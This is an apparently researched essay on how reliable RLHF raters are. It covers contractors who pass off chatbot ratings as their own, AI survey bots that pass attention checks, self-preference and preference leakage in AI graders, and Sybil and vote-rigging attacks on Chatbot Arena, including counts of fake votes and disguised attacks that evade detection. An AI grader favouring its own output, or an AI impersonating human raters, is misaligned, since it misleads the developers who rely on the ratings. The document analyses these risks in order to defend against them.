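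Xu and Malkin also found that the suspected AI users' written answers resembled one another more than other people's did. Only 67% of the suspected users passed a simple reading check, compared with 91% of everyone else, although the leading chatbots answered it correctly. They think some of these people may have used AI for the written questions and then clicked carelessly through the rest. Most RLHF comparisons are choices without any writing, so a developer would have fewer signs of AI use, and the ratings could be a mixture of a chatbot's opinions and random clicks.

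Anthropic published its early project, which relied largely on Mechanical Turk, months before ChatGPT was released. A developer who copied its recruitment methods today could get very different raters.

### The dispute over synthetic respondents

AI systems can also complete surveys without human help. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks. Westwood concluded that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer came from a human.

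Checks like these can raise the share of AI respondents in the data. Suppose 5% of respondents are AI systems that always pass a check, and real people pass it 90% of the time. The check removes only people, so AI systems make up 5.5% of those who remain. Westwood's result shows that attention checks no longer distinguish people from capable AI, but it doesn't show how many respondents are AI.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that the threat from AI survey respondents is overstated. They distinguish between people who use AI to help with their answers, AI agents that complete a survey when given a link, and AI agents that maintain an account on a survey platform by themselves. Westwood demonstrated only the second kind. The third would also need a believable history and would have to get past the platform's monitoring of devices and behaviour. They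 add that Westwood withheld the code, so nobody can check the result independently, although there are obvious reasons not to publish a working tool for survey fraud.

Their reply doesn't estimate how common AI respondents are. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published Westwood's study, rejected the reply in May 2026. One of the five signatories works for Prolific and another used to advise it, so they have an interest in the outcome. But their distinction between what an AI can do and what is happening on the platforms is sound.

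*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026) reports lower figures. It tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and detected AI agents in 11–16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and in no more than 1% on any other platform. Even the detected responses looked more like those of old-fashioned bots than of modern language models. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), Prolific funded the study and built the detection tool. In a trial, the tool correctly classified all 125 surveys completed by AI and all 124 completed by people. Westwood objects that outside researchers can't examine the tool.

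In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) found higher rates using a separate set of tests they developed and ran on seven platforms. In the preprint, between 6% and 41% of participants failed, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. If online participants were as attentive as those tested in person and the tests caught every AI agent, about 4% to 40% of participants would be AI agents, depending on the platform. Online participants are probably less attentive, so some of those who failed may have been careless humans. The lower figures in the Prolific-funded study may also be partly because it recruited people with high approval ratings.

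These estimates are hard to reconcile fully, but both studies found that the choice of platform matters a great deal. Neither measured the contractors who rate commercial chatbots. Those contractors have usually passed entry tests and signed contracts, which should make fully automated accounts rarer among them, but Cox's reporting shows that some still use AI.

Several researchers think careless humans are still the bigger problem. The Prolific-funded study found that differences in human data quality between types of platform were several times larger than the effect of AI agents or AI-assisted answers. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, Litman draws the same conclusion from more than ten years of work on online data. Another researcher, Sulik, recommends making surveys less frustrating and boring, which might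 also improve ratings from contractors who have too little time or training for their tasks.

A test meant to remove AI agents from a rater pool can remove more humans than agents. If 1% of the pool are AI agents, and the test catches all of them but wrongly flags 2.4% of humans, about 70% of the raters it removes will be human.

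## What changes when the raters are AI models?

Some contractors secretly submit a chatbot's ratings as their own, but developers also use AI raters openly. These models score or compare another model's answers, usually by following written instructions.

### How an AI's grades train another AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained an Anthropic assistant to be harmless without any human labels for harm. They began with a model that had learned to be helpful from human ratings, and gave it prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The model wrote an answer, criticised it using a written principle, and rewrote it. After training on the rewritten answers, the model wrote two answers to each prompt, and an AI grader chose the one that better fitted a principle. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices together with human ratings of helpfulness,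 then used reinforcement learning as in RLHF.

Anthropic's researchers used roughly ten principles, which they admitted choosing in a "fairly ad hoc" way. The company now has a much more developed document, Claude's constitution. Azar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses it in training to produce synthetic data and rank responses.

Other researchers use rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria for a particular prompt. A rubric for a medical question might include "tells the user to seek emergency care". The grader checks each criterion, and the results become the reward.

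### Whose approval is it?

An AI grader's verdict could reflect the approval of the people who wrote its principles, the people whose ratings shaped the grader, or the grader itself. These groups overlap in practice. Askell and Carlsmith list "several Claude models" among the contributors to Claude's constitution, so AI models helped write the principles as well as apply them. If developers trained the grader on contractors' ratings, the contractors' tastes can influence a new model they never rated.

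An AI grader has more influence over the verdict when a principle leaves more open to interpretation. It has almost nothing to decide when it checks that an answer "contains no commas", but it has to work out what counts as harm when told to "choose the less harmful answer". A developer could measure the grader's influence by regrading the same answers twice, once with the same grader and reworded principles, and once with a different grader and the original principles. If changing the grader reverses more verdicts than rewording the principles, the people who wrote the principles have less control than they might think.

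Of the roles Coyne describes, extension suits an AI grader best, because the designers can compare its verdicts with their own and overrule it. A grader can also supply evidence on questions where it has a good record. It is much harder to see how a grader could have authority, since a model isn't a member of the population it would represent.

AI graders can easily outweigh human raters. If a developer adds 900,000 AI comparisons to 100,000 human ones and counts them equally, the AI grader gets 90% of the weight.

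### The case for AI graders

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, and a developer that changes its policy on harm may need tens of thousands of new ones. With an AI grader, the developer can edit a principle the grader follows and run the grading again. Outsiders can also read a list of ten principles, whereas nobody can summarise the combined effect of tens of thousands of separate ratings.

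AI raters can also produce good results. Crowdworkers judged Anthropic's model, which was trained on AI labels for harm, less harmful at a given level of helpfulness than models trained on human labels for harm. The comparison somewhat favoured the new method, because the researchers told the crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, whereas earlier human raters had rewarded evasiveness. But those earlier ratings also show that human raters can teach a model bad habits.

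AI graders don't get tired or bored, and they can check work that most contractors couldn't. They can also be more consistent than people who contradict their own earlier ratings, although changing the order of the options can still change a model's verdict.

However, consistency is also a drawback, because an AI grader with a flawed standard for good answers may apply it in every comparison, and the reward model will learn it. Other ratings will probably cancel out a random mistake by a tired contractor.

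### Graders that mark their own work

Self-preference is a grader's tendency to score its own answers too generously. A high score for its own work may reflect better work rather than bias, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) recommends comparing the grader's scores with independent judgments of quality.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, could do this exactly, because they used tasks that a program can check. Twelve models wrote answers and then graded everyone's, including their own. In one task, the graders judged whether computer programs would pass 5,685 tests. For each grader, the researchers took the programs that actually failed a test and calculated

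$$\text{self-preference ratio} = \frac{\text{share of its own failures that it passed}}{\text{share of unrelated models' failures that it passed}}$$

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. GPT-5's ratio was 20, Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 1.8, and that of Alibaba's largest Qwen model was 0.8. GPT-5's ratio might be high partly because it writes good programs, which makes its failures harder to spot, but among programs of similar difficulty the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four difficulty groups. GPT-5 was also the most accurate grader, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so a grader can have a very high ratio and still make few mistakes overall. On a second checkable task, following instructions such as "no commas", most ratios were slightly above 1, but only two were clearly above it.

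The bias also appeared on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by people. After adjusting for its general strictness, GPT-5 scored its own answers 4 to 5 points out of 100 higher than a panel of five graders did. Google's small Gemma 4B scored its own almost 11 points higher, while Meta's Llama models showed no strong preference for their own. HealthBench has no answer key, so these figures depend on how good the panel is. *UDA* (2025) found similar variety on another benchmark, where some models rated their own answers lower than other graders did and some rated them much higher.

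Self-preference was much stronger when graders chose between two answers, the usual format in RLHF, than when they checked a rubric. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to make models exploit their reward sooner, but they didn't train any models to test this.

### Preference leakage

Using a different model as the grader doesn't solve the problem if the model being graded was trained on the grader's writing. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a small model, Mistral 7B, on each set of answers, then had the larger models compare the trained copies.

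The leakage score measures how far a grader's win rate for its own student exceeds the two graders' average win rate for that student, as a percentage of that average. If each grader gives its own student a 60% win rate and the other grader gives that student 40%, the average is 50%, and the 10-point excess gives a score of 20%. Leakage is common but not universal. The score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini but about zero for GPT-4o and Llama.

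| Relation between the grader and the model that wrote the training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had learned from the grader's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The graders could not reliably recognise their students' work, so they probably weren't favouring it deliberately. But a simple classifier correctly identified which student had written an answer 82% of the time. When the researchers had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell by about half. Graders seem to reward a familiar style even when they don't connect it with a particular model.

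Leakage fell to 5.2% when the student learned from the larger models' choices between answers instead of copying their answers. AI feedback may pass on less of a grader's preferences than AI-written examples do. However, developers often use both, and they may later use the student as a grader.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine AI models marked answers to difficult questions without an answer key. Across all nine graders, models whose mistakes resembled the grader's got higher marks, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although on a multiple-choice version of the test the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

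Shared errors can lead an AI grader to favor another model's answers even if it has no preference for that model or its style. A grader that gets a question wrong will mark the same wrong answer correct when another model gives it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one dataset, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

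### Why a thousand graders can be worth two

Adding graders helps only if their errors differ. Suppose n graders each score an answer, every grader's error has variance σ², and the correlation between any two graders' errors is r. The variance of their average score contains n variance terms and n(n − 1) covariance terms:

$$\text{Var}(\text{average}) = \frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)r\sigma^2}{n^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big(1 + (n-1)r\big)$$

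The average of m independent graders has a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent raters:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

| Correlation r | 10 graders | 100 graders | 1,000 graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 |

As the number of graders n grows, the effective number of independent graders approaches 1/r, where r is the correlation between graders, and can't exceed it. With a correlation of 0.5, a thousand graders are worth about two independent ones, and a million would be too.

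*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured r, the correlation between raters' errors, for nine models from seven families. The models judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other, and a verdict counted as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people. On the main dataset, r was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 2.2 independent raters, and adding more models with the same r could raise that to only about 2.6. All nine agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 9% of those. If their errors had been independent, unanimous verdicts would almost never have been wrong.

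People's errors are correlated too, because some items confuse everyone. Kohli estimated that ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent people, depending on the dataset. By the same formula, a thousand such people would be equivalent to about 6 to 12 independent people, while a thousand models like these would be equivalent to at most about 3 independent models.

Kohli's measure treats the majority opinion as correct, which is questionable when people are divided. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, instead compared the split of votes among 32 models with the split among 100 people. On three language tasks, the models' split matched the human one about as closely as the split among 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people would. A different panel of 32 models, judging whether online comments were toxic, was equivalent to only 1.5 people. They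 project that doubling the panel for the language tasks would add the equivalent of at most about a tenth of a person.

On a single item, a panel worth three people is still better than one person, and most of InstructGPT's comparisons were each labelled by only one contractor. But a reward model learns from many thousands of items, and across them the independent errors of different contractors tend to cancel out, while errors that all the models share remain.

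Both studies used classification tasks, though Kohli also found an effective number of 2.0 when the nine models chose between two chatbot answers. The models in both studies are no longer the newest. Kim, Goel and their colleagues found that models' errors grow more alike as the models improve, so newer ones may not be more independent.

### Mixed panels, peer ranking and human checks

Using graders from different developers is a reasonable defence against self-preference. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among five model families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. Mixing developers does much less to reduce shared errors. In Kohli's study, each of the three most correlated pairs consisted of models from different companies, and a panel with the best model from each of the seven families was equivalent to only 1.9 independent graders.

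It may be better to choose graders that make different mistakes. Li, Yu and Li started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two. The best replacements were usually less accurate individually, but they raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and a measure of its diversity by 25–56%. More sophisticated ways of combining votes helped little in Kohli's tests. The Dawid–Skene method did slightly worse than a simple majority on the main dataset, probably because it assumes that graders make errors independently.

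In peer ranking, models judge one another's answers. *Fortytwo* (Larin, Naumenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a network in which each model answers a question and then compares pairs of other models' answers, briefly explaining each choice. A Bradley–Terry model combines the choices, giving more weight to those made by models with better reputations. On a set of hard science questions, this method scored 85.9%, compared with 68.7% for a majority vote among the same models. Comparing answers can evidently identify a good minority answer that a vote would miss.

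But these questions have correct answers, so the result doesn't show that peer ranking would work for tact or political balance. The network stops a model from judging its own answer, but related models can still favour that answer. A model's reputation also depends partly on agreement with the consensus. If six of ten models share a mistake, the four that avoid it could lose influence even though they are right.

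Calibration means comparing graders' judgments with people's on a sample of answers and correcting for the difference. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each pairing of grader and graded model separately, because a grader can score one model too high and another too low. *Preference Leakage* tested GPT-4 on answers that people had already judged, including some written by models trained on its output. GPT-4 wrongly favoured these models more often than their opponents, by 17.8 points. Correcting its scores with a held-out set of examples cut this gap to 7.3 points, but changing the prompt did not reduce it.

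Calibration can't replace most of the human ratings, at least for the most advanced models. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if a grader is no more capable than the model it grades, no correction can reduce the number of reliable labels needed by more than half. The developer also has to decide who provides those labels, because calibration would move the graders towards the opinions of those people, whether they are company staff or contractors.

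## What can one actor with many fake identities do?

When one person opens a thousand accounts, the developer thinks it has heard from a thousand people, whereas a developer who runs a thousand copies of one AI grader knows that a single model is behind them all. Computer scientists call the use of fake accounts a Sybil attack, after a book about a woman with multiple personalities. The attacker doesn't have to lie about which answers are better. Someone who sincerely prefers brief answers and says so from 200 accounts distorts the result as much as someone who only pretends to prefer them.

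### How many accounts it takes

Suppose n honest raters each vote once between two answers, and a share q of them opposes the attacker's choice. The attacker's side starts with (1 − q)n votes and the other side has qn. The attacker wins by adding s fake votes such that

$$s + (1-q)n > qn, \qquad \text{which means} \qquad s > (2q-1)n$$

With 1,000 honest raters, 60% of them opposed, the attacker needs at least 201 accounts, or 16.7% of the enlarged pool of 1,201.

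| Honest raters opposed to the attacker | Fake accounts needed | Share of the enlarged pool |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 21 | 2.1% |
| 55% | 101 | 9.2% |
| 60% | 201 | 16.7% |
| 75% | 501 | 33.4% |
| 90% | 801 | 44.5% |

An attacker therefore needs the fewest fake accounts on questions that divide honest raters evenly. To get an outcome that nearly all of them dislike, the attacker needs almost as many fake accounts as there are honest raters.

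In the formula, n is the number of people who rate, not the number who use the system. Hearts are rare on Meta's chatbot, so an attacker there would only have to outnumber the few users who leave them.

The 201 accounts cost $201 at $1 each and $10,050 at $50 each. Checks that catch 90% of fake accounts raise the number needed to about 2,010 and multiply the cost by ten. But an attacker needs fewer accounts if the site doesn't limit how often each one can rate. If 41 fake accounts each rate five times as often as an honest rater, they have slightly more weight than 201 that rate at the normal frequency. Verifying identities without limiting activity therefore solves only part of the problem.

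Unlike a vote, RLHF has no threshold, so an attack that would lose a vote can still change a model. Suppose every account compares the same two answers once, τ is 0.1, and the starting model is equally likely to write either answer. In the exact solution, the trained model writes the attacker's answer about 2% of the time with no fake accounts, 14% with 100, 50% with 201, and 95% with 400.

### Why websites can't simply exclude fake accounts

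John Douceur of Microsoft Research proved in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that a system without a trusted central authority can prevent one actor from posing as many only under unrealistic assumptions. He was writing about networks of computers that store copies of one another's files, where ten copies are no safer than one if the same person controls all ten machines.

Members of such a network can test newcomers by giving them a task that uses resources, such as solving a puzzle. An attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest honest member can pass ten tests at once. If members run the tests at different times, the attacker can reuse the same resources and create any number of identities. Vouching doesn't solve this, because once enough fake identities have joined, they can vouch for more. The network could exclude the attack completely only if everyone had roughly equal resources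 and all identities were tested at the same moment.

Attention checks and CAPTCHAs also test for a limited resource, human attention. They worked reasonably well when passing them required that attention, because nobody has a thousand times more of it than anyone else. Westwood's AI respondent passed nearly every attention check, so an actor using such a system is much less limited by their own attention.

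Even where the theorem applies, a system can make attacks harder or limit the harm they do. The theorem doesn't apply where a trusted body checks identities, and an AI company can be that body for its own contractors by checking their passports. Public voting sites and thumbs-up buttons are much closer to Douceur's setting, since most people would leave rather than show a passport to rate a chatbot.

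### What resistance gives up

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), by Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick, models what happens when people can change their names for free. Strangers meet in pairs, each can cooperate or cheat, and anyone who has cheated can come back under a new name. Since a newcomer might be a returning cheat, people have to treat newcomers badly until they have behaved well for a while. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement does much better.

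A developer can copy this by giving new accounts little weight until they have built up a record. This deters people who would otherwise abandon an account after getting caught, but it does little against an attacker who is willing to wait. It also penalises honest newcomers and occasional users who may never rate enough to count fully. As alternatives, Friedman and Resnick considered an entry fee, which excludes people who can't afford it, and an anonymous certificate that each person could get only once, an early version of proof of personhood.

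Reputation scores often fail to stop an attacker with many fake accounts, even if no respected account endorses the fakes. *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) shows that no useful symmetric measure of reputation can be Sybil-proof, or immune to manipulation through fake accounts. Many reputation measures are symmetric, meaning that an account's score depends only on the pattern of who has endorsed whom, and no account has special status. An attacker can build a fake copy of the whole network, in which some account has exactly the same pattern of endorsements as the most respected real account. A symmetric measure has to give both accounts the same score.

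Cheng and Friedman's remedy is to start from accounts that someone already trusts and measure how much trust can flow from them to everyone else. If honest people have given the attacker 3 units of trust, none of the attacker's fake accounts can receive more than 3. But a thousand accounts with 3 units each would still swamp a vote, so a voting system also has to limit their combined total. SumUp, a voting system from 2009, does this by tying the number of fake votes it counts to how many honest people have linked to the attacker, regardless of how many accounts the attacker has.

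Both methods depend on honest people rarely endorsing fake accounts. They also treat raters unequally, because somebody has to choose the starting accounts, and people with no connection to those accounts will have little influence however honest they are.

Conitzer's *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (2008) examines which voting rules give nobody a reason to vote more than once. It also requires that a rule treat the options alike and that nobody can lose by taking part. With two options, the most responsive rule that meets these conditions picks an option if every vote favours it and otherwise flips a coin, even if the split is 999 to 1.

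That proof assumes extra votes are free. In *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (2008), Liad Wagman and Conitzer gave each extra vote a cost. They found a rule for two options that resists fake votes and becomes almost certain to pick the majority's choice as the number of voters grows. This is probably the best theoretical argument for making identities costly. But the rule relies on nobody valuing the outcome at enormously more than an extra vote costs, which is doubtful when a company's sales depend on the result. A version that also resists groups who share the cost is much less likely to pick the majority's choice.

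DSybil, which Haifeng Yu and colleagues published in 2009, lets fake accounts vote and limits the harm they can do to recommendations. A user tries the items that the system recommends and reports which were good. The system then gives more weight to voters who had endorsed items this user liked. The expected number of bad recommendations is at most of the order of

$$D \log M$$

M is the largest number of fake accounts that vote on any one item. D is small when a few honest voters who share the user's taste have together found most of the good items. Because the bound grows with the logarithm of M, raising M from a thousand to a million only doubles it.

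DSybil assumes that users can tell whether an item was good once they have tried it, and that some honest voters share their taste. Each user ends up trusting different voters, so there is no single verdict for everybody. A developer training a single reward model can't easily do without one. The developer could put its own staff in the user's place, but voters would then gain weight by agreeing with the staff, which is also the problem with gold questions.

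### Rigging a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. The site fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes to produce a public ranking. A high rank is good publicity, so developers have a motive to cheat. Two studies from January 2025 simulated attacks on the ranking using about 1.7 million of the site's past votes, without interacting with the live site.

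*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimated how many votes an attacker would need. The leaderboard site hides the models' names until after the vote, but the researchers could recognise a chosen model's answers with about 95% accuracy. The table lists votes for or against the chosen model separately from the total comparisons the attacker has to request.

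| Change in rank | Votes | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| One place up or down, among the top five | 163–3,125 | 10,000–196,000 |
| From 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| One place up or down, between 125th and 129th | 126–259 | 9,000–16,000 |
| From 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

Attackers need far more comparisons than votes because the site picks models more or less at random, so most comparisons don't include their target. The largest figure for a one-place move was for pushing GPT-4o from third to fourth, partly because it already had more than 77,000 votes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from fifth to first with 3,127 fake votes, only about 6% of its final total. This share was well below the 16.7% in the earlier example because the top models were so close together.

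The study also estimated the cost of an attack:

$$\text{cost} = \left\lceil \frac{N}{m} \right\rceil c_{\text{account}} + N\, c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{setup}}$$

N is the number of actions, m is the number of actions the site allows per account, and the three c terms are the cost of an account, the cost of an action and a one-off cost. On a site with no defences, one account is enough and actions are almost free, so only the one-off cost remains, which the researchers estimate at $440.

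In the formula, requiring a login raises the cost of an account, a limit on activity lowers m, and a CAPTCHA raises the cost of each action. If the site allowed 100 comparisons per account and accounts cost $1 each, the 206,000 comparisons in the table would require 2,060 accounts and add $2,060. The researchers estimate that refusing to count repeated prompts would cost the attacker about $2.20 per action, which comes to roughly $453,000 for the same attack. But this might not stop a company from promoting its own model, because the company could hide a watermark in the model's answers and recognise them without the extra expense.

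These defences can also affect honest voters, who may vote differently or stay away once they have to log in. In tests, a statistical check for unusual voters caught attackers who voted at random when their model wasn't involved, but missed those whose other votes followed the public ranking. Publishing a slightly inaccurate ranking would expose more of these attackers, but everyone else who consulted the ranking would get the inaccurate version too.

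Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) found a more efficient attack in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*. The site calculates all the models' scores together, so a vote between two models can also change a third model's score. An attacker promoting one model can therefore use every comparison, not just the 1% or so that include that model. With 20,000 rigged votes, this raised models by about 10 places on average, compared with about 4 when the attacker used only comparisons that included the promoted model. In one demonstration, about 27,000 votes raised a small Microsoft model by 15 places.

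Those gains are for an attacker who always knows which models are competing. Min and colleagues also ran a more realistic simulation with 25 models, in which the attacker had to guess. The average gain was about 5 places for an attacker who had the site's past votes and 3 for one who had only the public scores. Many of the larger gains were also far from the top. In several of the tests, the model started in 92nd place, where rising ten places probably brings less publicity than rising one place in the top five.

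None of the defences that Min and colleagues tested stopped every attack. Suspending accounts that kept casting the same vote removed 80% of the gain from one of the simplest attacks. The statistical check for unusual voters caught one of the stronger attacks, but a disguised version of that attack lowered the detection rate to 20% and kept more than 85% of its gain.

Another defence discards votes that contradict the models' past results. Its strictest setting discards any win by an underdog when past scores give the favourite more than a 70% chance. This cut the gains of the two strongest attacks from 10 places to 6 and from 9 to 7. But if the favourite's true chance is 75%, the filter discards the quarter of honest votes that went to the underdog, and the favourite then seems to win every time. That is a large distortion of honest results for a filter that removes less than half of the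 attacker's gain.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* reports that Chatbot Arena already had bot protection, limits on activity and checks for malicious users, so the $440 estimate was not the price of attacking the real site. After working with the researchers, the site began to add logins and another CAPTCHA system. Its developers said they knew of no attempt to rig the ranking, although a careful attempt would look much like ordinary voting. The researchers accept that nobody could fully stop a rich attacker, who could hire many people to vote.

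A company can also climb the ranking without fake voters, in ways that checking voters' identities would not prevent. One way is to enter many versions of its model. Singh and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Meta privately tested 27 versions on the site before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the best score will be about two standard errors too high on average. The site tightened its policies in April 2025, after Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 that was tuned to please voters and was not the one it released to the public.

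### The trade in rater accounts

Paid raters have a simpler reason to use false identities: some accounts pay better than others. Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, pays people to write prompts and rank chatbots' answers, at rates that depend on the worker's country. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in Outlier accounts. One seller offered reporters using false names access to an Indian account for $25, and another offered them a European account for $70. The second seller took the $70, then another $30, and never handed over the account.

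One man told the reporters that he prepared ten fake accounts a day for work. Another complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his. Both were looking for business and may have exaggerated. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every worker must pass an identity check and that it investigates suspicious accounts. A student who works for the platform also said it had begun banning many more people.

At the two asking prices, the 201 accounts in the earlier example would cost between about $5,000 and $14,000. But these accounts earn money, which makes expensive identities a weaker defence. One seller advertised an account that paid $35 an hour, so a buyer who actually received it for $70 would recover the price in two hours of work.

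Most of the people AlgorithmWatch met seemed to want wages rather than influence over a model, but they can still distort the ratings. If one person does as much work on each of 40 accounts as a colleague does on one, that person's taste gets 40 times the weight. The developer may also have the wrong country on record for some accounts. If it gives Spanish raters extra weight because it has few of them, and some of the accounts listed as Spanish belong to people in Kenya, the weighting magnifies the error. Families also sometimes share an account, so several people count as one.

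An identity check at sign-up doesn't prevent any of this, because the account owner can pass it and then let somebody else do the work. AlgorithmWatch found taskers who offered to work on other people's accounts for a share of the pay. To stop them, a platform has to keep checking who is doing the work.

### Face checks and the Outlier complaints

Outlier's repeated checks are now the subject of legal complaints. On 27 October 2026, the Vienna-based privacy group noyb published *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, which announces five complaints against Scale AI under European data protection law. Two went to the Austrian regulator and one each to the regulators in France, Italy and the Netherlands. The group says Outlier has more than 900,000 workers and that they must go through an "invasive biometric verification" to earn money.

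*Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the complaints concern three practices. Workers allegedly have to pass repeated face checks run by a company called Persona. Outlier allegedly tracks them with advertising and analytics tools, some of which send data to companies such as TikTok and Facebook. Scale AI also allegedly ignored workers who asked for copies of their own data. No regulator has ruled on the complaints, and Scale AI says the claims are unfounded and that workers consent to its practices.

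Some of the data collection isn't in dispute. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Outlier's privacy policy covers identity documents, selfies and facial measurements, and that Scale AI may keep verification data for up to two years after a worker's last contact. On some projects, Scale AI also takes a screenshot about once a minute. Workers can refuse the screenshots, but then they can't do paid sessions on those projects. According to its notice, Scale AI relies on its own legitimate interests for this monitoring, not on workers' consent.

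Scale AI says that verification and monitoring prevent fraud, protect clients' secrets and ensure correct payment. The fraud is real, and repeated face checks make it harder to rent out an account. But noyb also complains about advertising trackers, which don't show that a worker is a real person with one account, so a platform could drop them without letting in more fake accounts.

Face checks are also less useful against duplicates than they seem, because they usually confirm only that a face matches a document. The same person could have another account under someone else's name. To find out, a platform would have to compare each new face with every other one. If two different people matched by mistake once in a million comparisons, a new worker compared with 900,000 others would have a 59% chance of at least one false match. The platform would have to investigate each match or turn away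 honest people.

### Other ways to limit fake raters

The table sets face checks beside four alternatives.

| Defence | What it limits | What can still get through | Privacy cost | Who loses out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated face checks | Rented accounts | Workers who copy a chatbot's answers | High, and it recurs | People without accepted documents, and people who object |
| Proof of personhood | Accounts per person | Borrowed or purchased credentials | Mostly at enrolment | People who can't or won't enrol |
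| Vouching | Fakes that no trusted member knows | Fakes that deceive an honest member | Reveals who trusts whom | Newcomers and isolated people |
| Caps on each account | The influence of one busy account | Many accounts that stay under the cap | Almost none | Prolific honest raters |
| Random invitations | Volunteers with many accounts | Invited people who sell their place | The organiser needs contact details | People missing from the register |

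Proof of personhood aims to show that an account belongs to one distinct human without revealing which one. World ID, developed by the company Tools for Humanity, uses a device that photographs a person's irises and converts the images into a unique code, so that nobody can enrol twice. In a "pseudonym party", proposed in 2008, people gather in person at a set time and each receives one token, without any scans. Nobody can be in two places at once, so this comes close to meeting both of Douceur's conditions, since everyone is tested at the same time and has exactly one body.

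With suitable cryptography, a person could prove to a rating site that they hold a valid credential without telling the site who they are. This would be much more private than sending every platform a passport and a selfie, but it would not stop people from selling or lending their credentials. The attacker in the earlier example would need to get credentials from 201 real people, which is harder than opening 201 email accounts but still possible where people are poor. A credential also would not show that its owner did the rating, since the owner could let a chatbot do it.

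The volunteer project Tournesol combines vouching with caps on voting power. Its users compare YouTube videos, and it turns the comparisons into public scores. *Solidago* (Hoang et al., 2022) describes the method. Users with an email address from certain trusted domains start with some trust, and users can pass trust on by vouching for others. An account's trust helps determine its voting rights. Accounts with little trust still count, but Solidago limits their combined voting power.

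Solidago also limits how far any account can move a score. An ordinary average has no such limit, because one absurd rating can drag it anywhere. Solidago instead uses a modified median, which in simplified form is the score θ that minimises

$$\frac{\theta^2}{2L} + \sum_i w_i\,|\theta - \theta_i|$$

Here θ_i is the score that user i's comparisons imply, w_i is that user's voting right, and L is a constant. The first term pulls the result towards zero, and each user pulls with a fixed force of w_i, however extreme their score is. Adding a user with voting right w therefore moves the result by at most L × w. A thousand fake accounts with that voting right could move it by up to 1,000 × L × w, so the cap protects the score only if vouching keeps the fake accounts' combined voting rights small.

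RLHF developers could borrow the simpler part of this by limiting how much each rater contributes to the reward model. The trust rules are more troublesome because, if the trusted email domains belong mostly to universities, graduates and their friends start with more influence than everyone else. That makes the rules a poor way to find out what the public wants from a chatbot, though they may be acceptable for rating educational videos.

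Developers can also stop accepting volunteers and invite raters at random from a list that somebody else keeps, such as an electoral register. An attacker then gains nothing by opening more accounts and would have to add false names to the register itself. Suppose an attacker added 1,000 false names to a register of 50 million, and the developer invited 10,000 people to fill 1,000 places. An average of 0.2 invitations would go to false names. In an open call, the same 1,000 identities could make up half of a pool with 1,000 honest members.

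In that example, nine out of ten people declined, so the panel is still partly self-selected. Registers also leave out many migrants and people without a fixed address. The organiser has to make sure that the invited person does the rating, which may again require some form of identity check, though for 1,000 people instead of 900,000. A panel of this size also can't supply the constant feedback that companies get from their users.

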